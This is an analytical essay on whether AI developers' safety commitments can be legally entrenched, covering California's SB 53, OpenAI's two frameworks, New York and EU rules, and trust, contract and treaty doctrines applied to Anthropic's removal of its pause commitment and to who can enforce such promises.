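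Critics reply that a legislature should not be able to entrench bad decisions so easily. Levinson and Sachs summarise the main objections that later legislators know more than earlier ones and that a narrow or extreme majority could lock in its views just before losing an election. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, adds that entrenchment could be unfair to later generations and help special interests. He also objects that Posner and Vermeule never settle whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes. They do leave that question open, which is a serious gap in a proposal for holding people to rules they no longer want.

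Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, would generally accept entrenchment only if the legislature needed a supermajority to pass the measure as well as to repeal it. Requiring a supermajority for passage should produce better measures and stop a bare majority from entrenching its own preferences. This seems the best answer to the worry about narrow majorities, though it doesn't help when new information shows that an entrenched rule should change.

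The democratic objection to entrenchment is weaker for a company than for a legislature, because directors who make a safety commitment harder to loosen are restricting later directors, whom the public did not elect. The people at risk from a dangerous model have no vote whether or not the commitment is entrenched. But the objection that successors know more still applies.

### California's Senate Bill 53

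Most legal experts would therefore expect that a legislature could repeal any AI statute it passed. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a further weakness, because the companies it regulates write many of the rules it enforces. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main terms on these developers' safety frameworks are as follows.

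| Subject | What the statute provides |
|---|---|
| Amendment | The developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it |
| Notice | It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, including for failing to follow its own framework |
| Enforcer | Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty |

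In terms of the bicycle example, the statute penalises riding in the park but lets the cyclist rewrite the ban. The statute still requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and reviews them before deployment. So the developer can raise every threshold in its framework, but it cannot delete the section on thresholds.

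The notice can also come after the company has acted on the change. A company might weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the old published text still bound the company on 2 March, but the statute is not explicit about this. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter because it required the company to publish a change before acting on it.

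For the smallest company in this category, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so legal costs and embarrassment may matter more. SB 53 should be most effective against a company that would quietly ignore its framework, because the company must either risk a penalty or publicly announce a weaker framework. It offers much less protection against a company willing to make that announcement.

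The California legislature could repeal SB 53 by a simple majority with the governor's signature, and Congress could override it with a federal law. If voters had adopted the same rules by initiative, the legislature would normally need their approval to loosen them. Congress could still override the rules, and companies could still rewrite their frameworks.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

A company can also choose which of its promises to put in the document that the law enforces. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI presents it as the framework that California's SB 53 requires.

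Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two documents. The main differences are these.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, for the risk that they circumvent oversight |
| A model reaches the highest capability level | OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified safeguards | No equivalent duty to stop |
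| Release | The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient | No deployment while the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Harmful manipulation | Not a tracked category | Included, but still exploratory |
| Breach | SB 53 does not penalise it directly | Penalty under SB 53 |

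Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" and says it casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to whatever it leaves out. When OpenAI (2026) published the document, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Splitting the promises between two documents is only weak evidence about OpenAI's intentions, because a cautious lawyer would advise any company to keep optional promises out of a document that carries penalties, and Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. But the split leaves OpenAI's strictest promise, to stop developing a model, in the document without a direct penalty.

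The Frontier Governance Framework contains a release condition, but OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable through what it calls a "holistic judgment". The document is also easy to change. OpenAI's legal department oversees revisions. Material revisions go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but the text does not require either body to approve them. OpenAI publishes its reasons for material revisions within 30 days of the update.

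OpenAI had to apply the strictest terms of its Preparedness Framework in the summer of 2026. The framework calls for an update before any model reaches the critical level, because it doesn't yet specify safeguards for such models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation as its Astra model approached that level in cybersecurity. On 18 August it announced that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and by September it had classed Astra as critical without publishing the update. The framework appears to have slowed OpenAI down even without a penalty, but the company was choosing the safeguards when it already had a model that needed them.

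SB 53 may still apply indirectly to the Preparedness Framework. It bars materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that advertised a framework while ignoring it could face a penalty, but it could avoid the penalty by openly withdrawing the framework.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

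Williams and Freund point out that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. This somewhat entrenches the general custom of publishing a framework in practice, since a company that abandoned it would now have to deal with several governments. It gives much less protection to any particular promise within a framework.

New York's RAISE Act nearly put a release condition into law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The revised act, due to take effect in January 2027, adds an oversight office and allows penalties of up to $1 million for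 a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A future legislature and governor could weaken the act again by amending it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than either state law. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the European Commission can question their judgment. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers that breach the underlying AI Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

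A developer can leave the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it must then show another way of complying with the AI Act. Changing the act requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states, so no single government can repeal it. This makes the act hard to repeal, but the same institutions can loosen it when they agree. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk systems before they had taken effect.

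The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint as a "reverse federalism" that would write three state measures, SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, into US federal law. A federal statute would be harder to repeal than any one of these, because both houses of Congress and the president would normally have to agree. But if it also replaced the state laws, a single repeal would remove all of their rules.

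The three major bills before Congress in December 2026 would avoid that risk by leaving stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much they would set in advance. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would depend heavily on the regulator's judgment. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally cause to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

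A rule that requires a regulator to approve each model before release should survive neglect better than a power to block releases. If a later administration cut the regulator's staff, a power to block would go unused and models would be released by default. Under an approval rule, the same cuts would delay releases, although companies would then press the regulator to approve everything or press Congress to repeal the rule.

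Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. The people making the first decisions under the law might therefore have had no part in passing it.

Dario Amodei's proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would also need legislation. He calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. The wait would set a condition on internal use, which most release rules don't cover, and it would apply to every developer, so no company could escape it by pointing to a less careful rival. But it would restrain only the companies, and Congress could shorten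 it to a week at any time by an ordinary vote.

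## When changed circumstances release or rewrite a commitment

Entrenchment makes a rule hard to repeal, which is a problem if the world changes so much that even the people who wrote it would want to drop it. Courts deal with this through doctrines of changed circumstances, which let them rewrite an obligation or release someone from it. Different doctrines cover charitable trusts, contracts, treaties and court-supervised settlements.

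| Doctrine | What someone seeking release must show | Who decides | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cy-près | A charitable purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or, in many states, wasteful | A court | A similar purpose |
| Equitable deviation | Because of changes the founder did not expect, a term now obstructs the trust's purpose | A court | A new term, with the same purpose |
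| Impracticability | An event that both sides assumed would not happen has made performance impracticable | A court, if the other side sues | An end to the duty, or a pause while the obstacle lasts |
| Frustration of purpose | Such an event has destroyed the main point of the contract | A court, if the other side sues | An end to the duty |
| Fundamental change of circumstances | An unforeseen change in an essential basis of a treaty has radically transformed what remains to be done | The states by negotiation, or an international court if both accept its authority | Termination, withdrawal or suspension |
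| The *Rufo* standard | Facts or law have changed significantly since a court-supervised settlement | The supervising court | A change suited to the new circumstances |

In all six, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the change. Under AI safety policies, it usually falls on outsiders who disagree with the company's decision that circumstances have changed.

### The Buck Trust

Cy-près comes from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". According to Johnson's *Limiting Dead Hand Control of Charitable Trusts*, most courts traditionally require three things before they will use it: a valid charitable trust, a purpose that has become illegal, impossible or impracticable, and a donor who had a general charitable intention. *Beyond Donor Intent* explains that if the donor cared only about the original purpose, the money goes back to the donor or the donor's estate.

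The law professor Susan Gary gives two examples in *Restricted Charitable Gifts*. The purpose of a fund to cure a disease becomes impossible once somebody finds the cure. A fund may become wasteful if its investments come to produce far more income than its purpose needs. Pennsylvania's statute now lists waste as a ground for cy-près, as a judge noted in a separate opinion published by Pennsylvania Courts.

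The best-known dispute over a charitable trust with too much money concerned the bequest of Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, who died in 1975. She left most of her estate for the care of the needy and other charitable purposes in Marin. *The Buck Trust* (Dale 1987) reports that her executors claimed a tax deduction of about $11.7 million for her shares in an oil company, and that Shell bought the shares in 1979 for more than $253 million. Marin was the second-wealthiest county in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation distributed the money, and according to its own account, *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, the foundation was soon spending three times as much in Marin as in all the other Bay Area counties combined.

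In 1984 the foundation asked a court for permission to spend some of the money elsewhere in the Bay Area, where it could do more good. Nobody seriously argued that spending it in Marin was illegal or impossible, so the case depended on the meaning of "impracticable". The foundation's own files hurt its case. In January 1983 its director had written that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the trust's income and would for at least five years. A consultant had advised that no level of giving was likely to eliminate a community's needs. When the foundation accepted the trust, it had known what the shares were worth.

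Judge Homer Thompson refused the request in August 1986, holding that inefficiency does not make a use of charitable money impracticable. The foundation had already agreed to hand the trust to a new Marin-based body in return for more than $6 million in legal fees and transition costs, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust*. Nobody appealed, so the ruling does not bind other courts.

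The foundation's rules also included a "variance power", which let its distribution committee depart from a donor's instructions by unanimous vote, without going to court. The committee never reached unanimity. Buck's lawyer testified that he had not known about this power and would not have recommended the foundation if he had. People who relied on Anthropic's promise to pause but gave little weight to the clause that let its board rewrite the policy made a similar mistake.

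The court then read the will more broadly than the foundation had. Dale points out that Buck required the money to be spent in Marin but did not limit the benefits to Marin's residents. Judge Thompson later considered 21 proposals for major projects that would benefit "all humankind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*. A research institute in Marin could help people everywhere without any change to the terms. An AI company that finds a commitment too restrictive should also check what the existing wording allows before it asks for release.

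### The Barnes Foundation

Equitable deviation applies when the purpose still makes sense but a term gets in its way. Albert Barnes set up a foundation in the Philadelphia suburb of Merion to teach people about art, using his collection of Impressionist and modern paintings. His terms prohibited loans and required the paintings to stay exactly where they hung when he died in 1951.

In 2002 the Barnes Foundation was short of money and asked Judge Stanley Ott of the Montgomery County Orphans' Court, which handles trusts, to let it move its gallery five miles to central Philadelphia. Ott ruled at first that it could move only if this was the least drastic departure from Barnes's wishes. According to Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood*, he required the foundation to find out how much it could raise by selling undisplayed art and a country property, and to study whether the new gallery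 made economic sense. He also scolded a deputy attorney general for "cheerleading" for the foundation's plans, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He approved the move in 2004 and declined to reopen the case in 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barnes Foundation's disputed relocation is upheld by judge*.

Courts are much more willing to change a founder's terms to save the founder's purpose than to improve on that purpose. The Barnes Foundation could argue that it might not survive on its existing terms, and it planned to show the same pictures in the same arrangement. The Buck Trust, by contrast, was in excellent financial health, and its distributors wanted to help different people.

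However, some of the pressure on the Barnes Foundation came from people who wanted the move. Three other foundations had offered to help it raise $150 million, but only if the court approved. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests* reported that Ott treated the offer as an important consideration, and quoted a worry that rich donors would learn to sway courts by adding or withholding funds. An investor could similarly offer an AI company money it needs, but only if the company drops a release condition. The company could then truthfully say that it could not afford to keep its promise.

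Small changes also add up, and a judge who considers only the latest request may never notice how little of the original commitment is left. The foundation went to court at least 20 times after Barnes's death to change parts of his terms, according to WHYY's *Barnes move leaves tangled legal legacy, lingering hard feelings*. In 2023 a court let it lend some works and temporarily move others around the building, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation*.

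Johnson's more basic objection is that the line between a trust's purpose and its administration is largely an illusion. A judge who calls a term administrative can change it under the lenient test for deviation, but one who calls it substantive must apply the stricter test for cy-près. The Merion location could have been an administrative detail or part of what Barnes wanted. In another Pennsylvania case, the trustees of Girard College, a school for disadvantaged children founded under an 1830s will, wanted to suspend its boarding programme and its high school grades. The Orphans' Court in Philadelphia refused, as Simpson (2016) recounts in an appeal opinion.

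Founders can make these cases easier to resolve by ranking their aims. Leslie (2012), in *Time to Sever the Dead Hand*, describes how the painter Georgia O'Keeffe gave 101 works of art to Fisk University, a historically Black university in Nashville, and banned it from selling any of them. Sixty years later, Fisk was close to insolvency. O'Keeffe had wanted to help Fisk, keep the collection together and keep it in the South, but had not said which mattered most. After six years of litigation and two appeals, a court let Fisk sell a half share to an Arkansas museum for $30 million. An AI company that promises to keep its models safe and also intends to stay at the frontier should say in advance which aim takes priority if they conflict.

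### Contracts and the price of performance

Contract law excuses people less readily, because the other side has usually paid for the promise and may have paid to avoid the risk that came about. The simplest excuse is physical impossibility. In *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863), an English court excused the owners of a music hall that burned down before the concerts they had agreed to host.

American courts have since widened this excuse to impracticability, but higher costs alone are rarely enough. In 1956, Egypt closed the Suez Canal after a shipping company had agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for the US government. Going around Africa added about $44,000 to a voyage priced at about $306,000. In *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States* (1966), a federal appeals court refused to make the government pay the difference. The longer route was available, the ship and its cargo could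 manage it, and the company had known that trouble over the canal was possible.

Under frustration of purpose, both sides can still perform, but one no longer has any reason to want the contract. In *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a man had hired rooms in London to watch King Edward VII's coronation procession, which did not take place because the king fell ill. The rooms were still available, but the court excused him from paying the balance because both sides had understood that he was hiring them to see the procession.

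A fall in a contract's value does not by itself release a party. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a California car dealer had leased premises to sell new cars a few months before wartime rules restricted their sale. The state's supreme court held him to the lease because he could still use the premises, the landlord had offered to relax the terms, and anyone in the trade could have foreseen the restrictions. The court reasoned that if a risk is foreseeable and the contract does not provide for it, the promisor has probably accepted it.

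A temporary obstacle normally suspends a duty instead of ending it. If someone has promised to do one of two things and one becomes impossible, they must usually do the other. An if-then commitment often has this form, since the company promises either to have certain safeguards ready or to delay the model. If nobody can build the safeguards in time, the company can still delay.

### Hungary and the Danube dams

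States have no legislature above them to release them from a bad agreement, so treaty law itself has to balance stability against change. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. A state cannot do so if the treaty fixes a boundary or if the change resulted from its own breach.

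Under the convention's procedure, a state that wants to leave a treaty because circumstances have changed must start by notifying the other parties, and it must normally wait at least three months before leaving. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement.

Hungary tested Article 62 in a dispute over two dams. In 1977 it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build them together on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989, amid protests about the environmental damage, and declared the treaty at an end in 1992. It argued that communism had collapsed, the project had become less profitable, and scientists and lawyers now took environmental harm more seriously.

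The International Court of Justice rejected all of this in 1997. It found that the two countries' political systems were not closely enough tied to the treaty's purpose, which was to produce power, control floods and improve navigation. It found that profits might have fallen, but not by enough to transform the parties' obligations. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty already had articles that let the parties take it into account. The court said the stability of treaties requires that this plea succeed only in exceptional cases.

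Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the Danube on its own territory, which the court also found unlawful. But the court held that wrongdoing on both sides had not ended the treaty, and it told Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the project, to negotiate. An agreement with a provision for taking new knowledge into account can thus be harder to escape than a rigid one, because the parties are expected to use that provision.

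### The Suffolk County jail

Court-supervised settlements need more flexibility because they often govern an institution for decades. In 1979, Boston officials settled a lawsuit over unconstitutional conditions in an old jail by agreeing to build a new one with single cells. The number of prisoners grew much faster than expected, and in 1989, with the new jail still under construction, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells.

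The lower court refused to modify the settlement, relying on an old rule that required proof of a "grievous wrong". In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the US Supreme Court replaced that rule with an easier test and sent the case back. Someone who wants to modify a settlement must show a significant change in facts or law, and the modification must suit that change. New facts may qualify if they make compliance substantially more burdensome, create unforeseen obstacles or make enforcement harmful to the public.

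The court also limited this flexibility. Officials who had actually anticipated the change would normally remain bound by the settlement, unless they could show that they had agreed to it in good faith and made a reasonable effort to comply. Lack of money could not excuse unconstitutional conditions. Judges were not to use changed circumstances to reduce a settlement to the constitutional minimum.

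Of these doctrines, the *Rufo* standard fits AI commitments best. It assumes that a long-running duty will need adjustment, but the promisor has to persuade someone else and can ask for only as much relief as the new problem requires.

### Questions the doctrines share

The legal tests differ in wording and strictness, but judges keep returning to the same five questions:

- Was the change foreseeable when the promisor made the commitment?
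- Did the promisor cause it?
- Does it defeat the purpose of the commitment, or only make it more expensive to keep?
- Is the relief no wider than the change requires?
- Does someone other than the promisor decide?

A bad answer to one of these questions does not always defeat a request to change a commitment. Whether the change in circumstances was foreseeable matters a lot in contracts, because the parties could have written a clause to cover it or adjusted the price. It matters less in a trust, where the founder is dead and holding to the original terms would punish the beneficiaries. The public is in a similar position with a deployment commitment, because it had no part in the drafting but bears much of the risk.

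### Anthropic's case for release

Anthropic's commitment to pause was a voluntary policy, not a trust or a contract, and no court applied these tests when the company ended it. The tests are still a fair way to judge whether its reason was good enough. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Competition was foreseeable. When METR introduced the idea of scaling policies in 2023, it discussed the risk that cautious developers would slow down while others rushed ahead, as Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It suggested an escape clause under which a company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic considered the same risk in its first policy and refused to treat ordinary competition as an excuse. A judge following *Lloyd v. Murphy*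 would find that Anthropic had accepted that risk.

Anthropic's best answer is that it foresaw competition but not the other changes. It had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help coordinate safeguards. It says the thresholds instead proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and American policy turned towards competitiveness and growth. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had defended the old policy, argued that such policies had always depended on becoming regulation. If he is right, the prospect of regulation was an essential basis of the commitment, much as the procession was of the contract in *Krell v. Henry*.

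But the 2023 policy did not make the pause depend on regulation. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that the poor prospects for global action were already well known by 2026 and that the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws. Fixing flaws may be a good reason to change a policy, but it is closer to admitting a mistake than to showing that circumstances have changed.

Anthropic has a better answer on causation. It did not start the race, which would probably have continued without it. Competing with other companies did not breach its policy, so the rule that a state cannot rely on changes caused by its own breach would not count against it. Critics on LessWrong reply that Anthropic helped create the conditions it complains about by building some of the most capable models and discouraging talk of a pause. A company deserves some suspicion when its excuse is a pace it helped to raise,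 but Anthropic's share of the blame is too uncertain to settle the matter.

The two sides disagree most sharply about the commitment's purpose. If the purpose was to reduce the total risk from AI, pausing alone might defeat it by giving the lead to less careful companies. If the purpose was to stop Anthropic's own models from creating unacceptable risk, a pause would still achieve it, and competition would only make the pause more expensive. Anthropic now describes the old policy as a commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did, which favours the narrower purpose.

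The impossibility of building the strongest safeguards also does little to justify releasing Anthropic from its commitment, which was to build them or pause. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The Boston sheriff could ask for relief before his new jail opened, but the extra prisoners already existed, whereas Anthropic was relying on a forecast of how its rivals would react.

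Anthropic's case is weakest on how far the change went. The policy in force until February 2026 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. It also allowed temporary measures that gave the same assurance as the required ones but were faster or simpler to put in place. Anthropic could have kept the commitment to pause and used these provisions when needed, or suspended the commitment for a fixed period. Instead it removed the general duty to pause before any model had triggered it.

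In Anthropic's favour, it kept its existing safeguards, added public reports on risk and retained a duty to delay in two situations. Karnofsky also complains that the old policy was distorting plans and risk assessments in the meantime. That distortion would justify new rules for planning and reporting more readily than dropping the pause. He leans against waiting to use the escape clause, although he grants that waiting would not obviously have been wrong. Judge Ott would have asked for a study of the alternatives.

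Anthropic made the decision itself. Its board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as the policy required. The company can fairly reply that no suitable outside body existed and that it had never promised to ask one. Even so, the party seeking release also judged the evidence for it, which none of the legal doctrines would allow once the other side objected.

The answers support a narrower change than the one Anthropic made. A sympathetic judge applying the *Rufo* standard might have replaced the undefined higher safeguards with a duty to argue that a model was safe, and suspended the pause while a careless rival was close behind. The judge probably would not have removed the general duty to pause because of a prediction. People who think that pausing alone would make a catastrophe more likely will find this too strict, and they may be right about the policy.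 But their argument is that Anthropic should never have made the promise, not that later events released Anthropic from it.

### A safeguard that becomes obsolete

The same questions are much easier to answer when someone invents a better safeguard. Suppose a company has promised to screen every request about biology with a particular kind of filter, and its researchers then find a better method. Holding the company to the old filter would make the public less safe. Deviation is justified here because the purpose stays the same and only the means change. It hardly matters that the company could have foreseen the change or that its own research caused it.

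Showing that the new safeguard is better is the difficult part. Suppose the old filter stops 950 of 1,000 test attacks and the new one stops 970. If the 30 that get past the new filter all concern one dangerous pathogen, and the old filter blocked such attacks reliably, attackers will soon concentrate on that pathogen. The company should have to show that the new filter is at least as good as the old one, both on average and against each serious threat. It should also run both filters until an outside tester agrees that this has been shown.

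Under its current policy, Anthropic may change the details of its protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it says it will keep "equally or more robust measures" and report updates. This standard is sensible, but Anthropic judges its own compliance, and the public may learn of a change only from a later report.

Measures of effort become obsolete faster than measures of results. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic expected its security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security. If AI agents took over much of that work, the company's security could improve or worsen regardless of whether it stayed within that range. Changing such a figure is reasonable, but Johnson's warning applies here too, because a company could describe a weaker threshold as an update to its methods. Any change that allows a risk the old text would have prevented should count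 as a change of purpose and face the stricter test.

### A government demand for early release

A national-security demand is harder, because the government may know of a threat that it cannot disclose. For example, a company may have promised not to release a new model until outside experts have finished testing it. A defence agency then says that a hostile state is about to attack power stations, and it wants the model immediately for cyber defence.

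A company is normally excused from a contract if a binding legal order prevents it from performing, and informal government pressure can sometimes be enough. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued a manufacturer that had delivered its planes late after giving priority to military work during the Vietnam War. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer could rely on the government's informal requests, partly because officials had the statutory power to compel it if it refused. This excuse does not cover a company that merely wants a profitable defence contract.

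Whether early release defeats the commitment's purpose depends on the danger the condition was meant to prevent. If the worry is that the public will misuse the model, a few vetted officials could use it with little of that risk. If the worry is theft, the agency could run the model on a network at least as secure as the company's. But if the company does not yet know whether the model will follow instructions, giving the model access to power stations could be more dangerous than an ordinary release, however urgent the attack.

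Emergencies are also foreseeable, so a company should provide for them before a government makes a demand. Anthropic's 2023 policy did so for an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments. That arrangement would offer little protection here, because the company would be consulting the same government that made the demand. A judge or another official with security clearance, from outside the agency making the demand, should confirm that the threat is real and that no model already cleared for release would suffice.

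If the demand passes that test, the agency should get the model only for the stated task and only while the threat lasts. The company should still finish the promised tests and withdraw the model if it fails them. Everyone else should wait until the model passes those tests. Otherwise, a week's emergency on one network could be used to justify releasing the model to millions of people.

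## Who has standing to enforce a commitment

The legal tests for changed circumstances matter only if somebody can take the company to court. Standing is the legal right to bring a claim. If a plaintiff lacks it, the court dismisses the case without deciding whether the defendant did anything wrong. In American federal courts, plaintiffs must normally show that they have suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant is responsible for it, and that a court order would probably help.

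The people a deployment commitment protects would often fail this test. Someone who might die in an engineered epidemic in 2040 cannot show an injury today, shares the risk with everyone else and probably does not know which safeguards the company has skipped. Some of those people have not been born. After the epidemic, survivors could prove an injury, but no court could undo it. Charity law has faced much the same problem, because a fund for the poor does not belong to any particular poor person.

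### The attorney general

In American states, the attorney general enforces charitable trusts on the public's behalf, a role that English law gave to the Crown's chief lawyer. New York's statute makes this a duty. The attorney general can ask a court to make trustees open their accounts, repay money or stop a sale. As *Restricted Charitable Gifts* explains, courts hold the power to change a charity's purposes, so the official who enforces the terms cannot also rewrite them.

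Many state attorneys general assign only a few lawyers to charities, and those lawyers may not hear of a breach unless somebody tells them. Most attorneys general are also elected. In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company, although his office had earlier encouraged the trust to diversify. He was running for governor, and the sale was deeply unpopular in the town of Hershey. He may have been right about the sale, but he had an electoral incentive to side with the protesters whether or not that served the trust's beneficiaries, who were schoolchildren and couldn't vote.

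An attorney general can also have a conflict of interest. In *Warren v. Board of Regents*, reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, two donors to an endowed chair at the University of Georgia claimed that an administrator had given the post to an unqualified friend. They argued that the attorney general could not represent the public because he also represented the university's governing board. The Georgia Court of Appeals disagreed, holding that a district attorney or a specially appointed lawyer could step in if there was a conflict, but this safeguard works only if one of them decides to act.

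### Donors and their heirs

A donor usually cares more than any official about what happens to the money. But under the traditional rule, a donor who has completed a gift cannot sue to enforce its terms unless the donor reserved that right.

*Russell v. Yale* (1999) shows how many people this rule can exclude. John Sterling, who died in 1918, left money for buildings at Yale, and his trustees used some of it for a divinity school quadrangle. When Yale decided in 1996 to demolish large parts of the quadrangle, one of Sterling's heirs sued, along with alumni donors and current students. The attorney general chose not to take part. A Connecticut appeals court held that none of the plaintiffs had standing. It reasoned that Sterling could not have sued if he had been alive, so his heir could not either, and that the students had not shown any special injury. The court dismissed the case without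 deciding whether Yale had broken the terms of the gift.

The New York Appellate Division took the opposite view in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). R. Brinkley Smithers, a recovered alcoholic, had promised a Manhattan hospital $10 million in 1971 for an alcoholism treatment centre. He stopped paying when he thought the hospital was ignoring his terms, and completed the gift in 1983 only after the hospital agreed to written restrictions. In 1995, a year after his death, the hospital announced it would sell the centre's building and move the patients into a hospital ward.

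His widow, Adele, demanded to see the accounts. The hospital then disclosed that it had been moving money out of the centre's endowment since before her husband died. After she alerted the attorney general, the hospital returned nearly $5 million, but not the income the endowment had lost. In 1998 the attorney general agreed to a settlement under which only $1 million from the sale of the building had to go to the gift fund, roughly 7% of the approximately $15 million a buyer was willing to pay.

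Adele Smithers sued on behalf of her husband's estate to enforce his gift to a hospital. The attorney general argued that she had no standing. His newly elected successor supported her call for a hearing on the building, then negotiated a better settlement, in which the hospital agreed to devote the entire net proceeds of the building's sale to the gift's purposes and restore the lost income. He then also argued that she had no standing. The court ruled that both the estate and the attorney general could enforce the gift. It noted that the attorney general had learned only from her court papers that the hospital had closed its detoxification unit.

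The dissenting judge pointed out that Smithers had agreed in 1981 to let the hospital sell the building, and that his widow kept objecting after the new settlement had met nearly all her original concerns. A donor's representative may be patient enough to uncover a breach but still unwilling to accept a sensible compromise.

Section 405(c) of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many American states have adopted, allows the settlor (the donor who created a charitable trust), "among others", to sue to enforce the trust. The official commentary, which the Maine Legislature published alongside its own version, explains that this departs from the older rule and leaves the attorney general's rights intact. *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 405* gives settlors the same right.

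However, the right may depend on the legal form of the gift. In *Hardt v. Vitae Foundation* (2009), the executors of an estate had given an anti-abortion charity more than $4.2 million for advertising in particular cities, on the understanding that it would raise matching funds. They claimed that nearly half of the money the charity spent went to administration. Missouri had adopted the code, but a state appeals court held that the code's rule on settlors covered only trusts, and this was an outright gift to a corporation. The court told the executors to complain to the attorney general, which they apparently had not done. A promise on an AI company's website is not a trust either. *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk sued OpenAI partly as an early donor, is the best-known attempt to use a donor's claim against an AI developer.

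Donors die, and section 405(c) does not expressly give their heirs the same right. Donors can also want things the public should not tolerate. *Restricted Charitable Gifts* describes a gift, restricted to white patients, to a Maryland nursing home. The donor had named another charity to receive the money if the gift failed, but the court struck out the restriction and let the nursing home keep the gift. An enforcer charged only with carrying out the founder's wishes would have argued against that result.

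### People with a closer connection

Some beneficiaries can sue because they have a special interest, which means the trust entitles them to something the general public does not get. New York's highest court let one group challenge a charity's dissolution because the group was small, clearly defined and had priority for the charity's money. The professors in the Georgia case had no special interest because they might never have been chosen for the chair. A special interest is therefore hard to establish when a danger threatens everybody.

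Co-trustees have a stronger position, because they share responsibility for the trust and can usually see its records. Under the code, a trustee who fails to take reasonable care to stop a colleague's serious breach can be liable for it too. A successor trustee can also sue a predecessor, so each generation of trustees can hold the previous one to account. But co-trustees may have approved the breach or may depend on their colleagues for reappointment.

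If the founder of a purpose trust names no enforcer, the code lets a court appoint one. Either kind of enforcer has the right to receive notices about the trust, but may lose interest or die. An enforcer may also have something to gain from a breach, as those who can enforce Anthropic's trust do.

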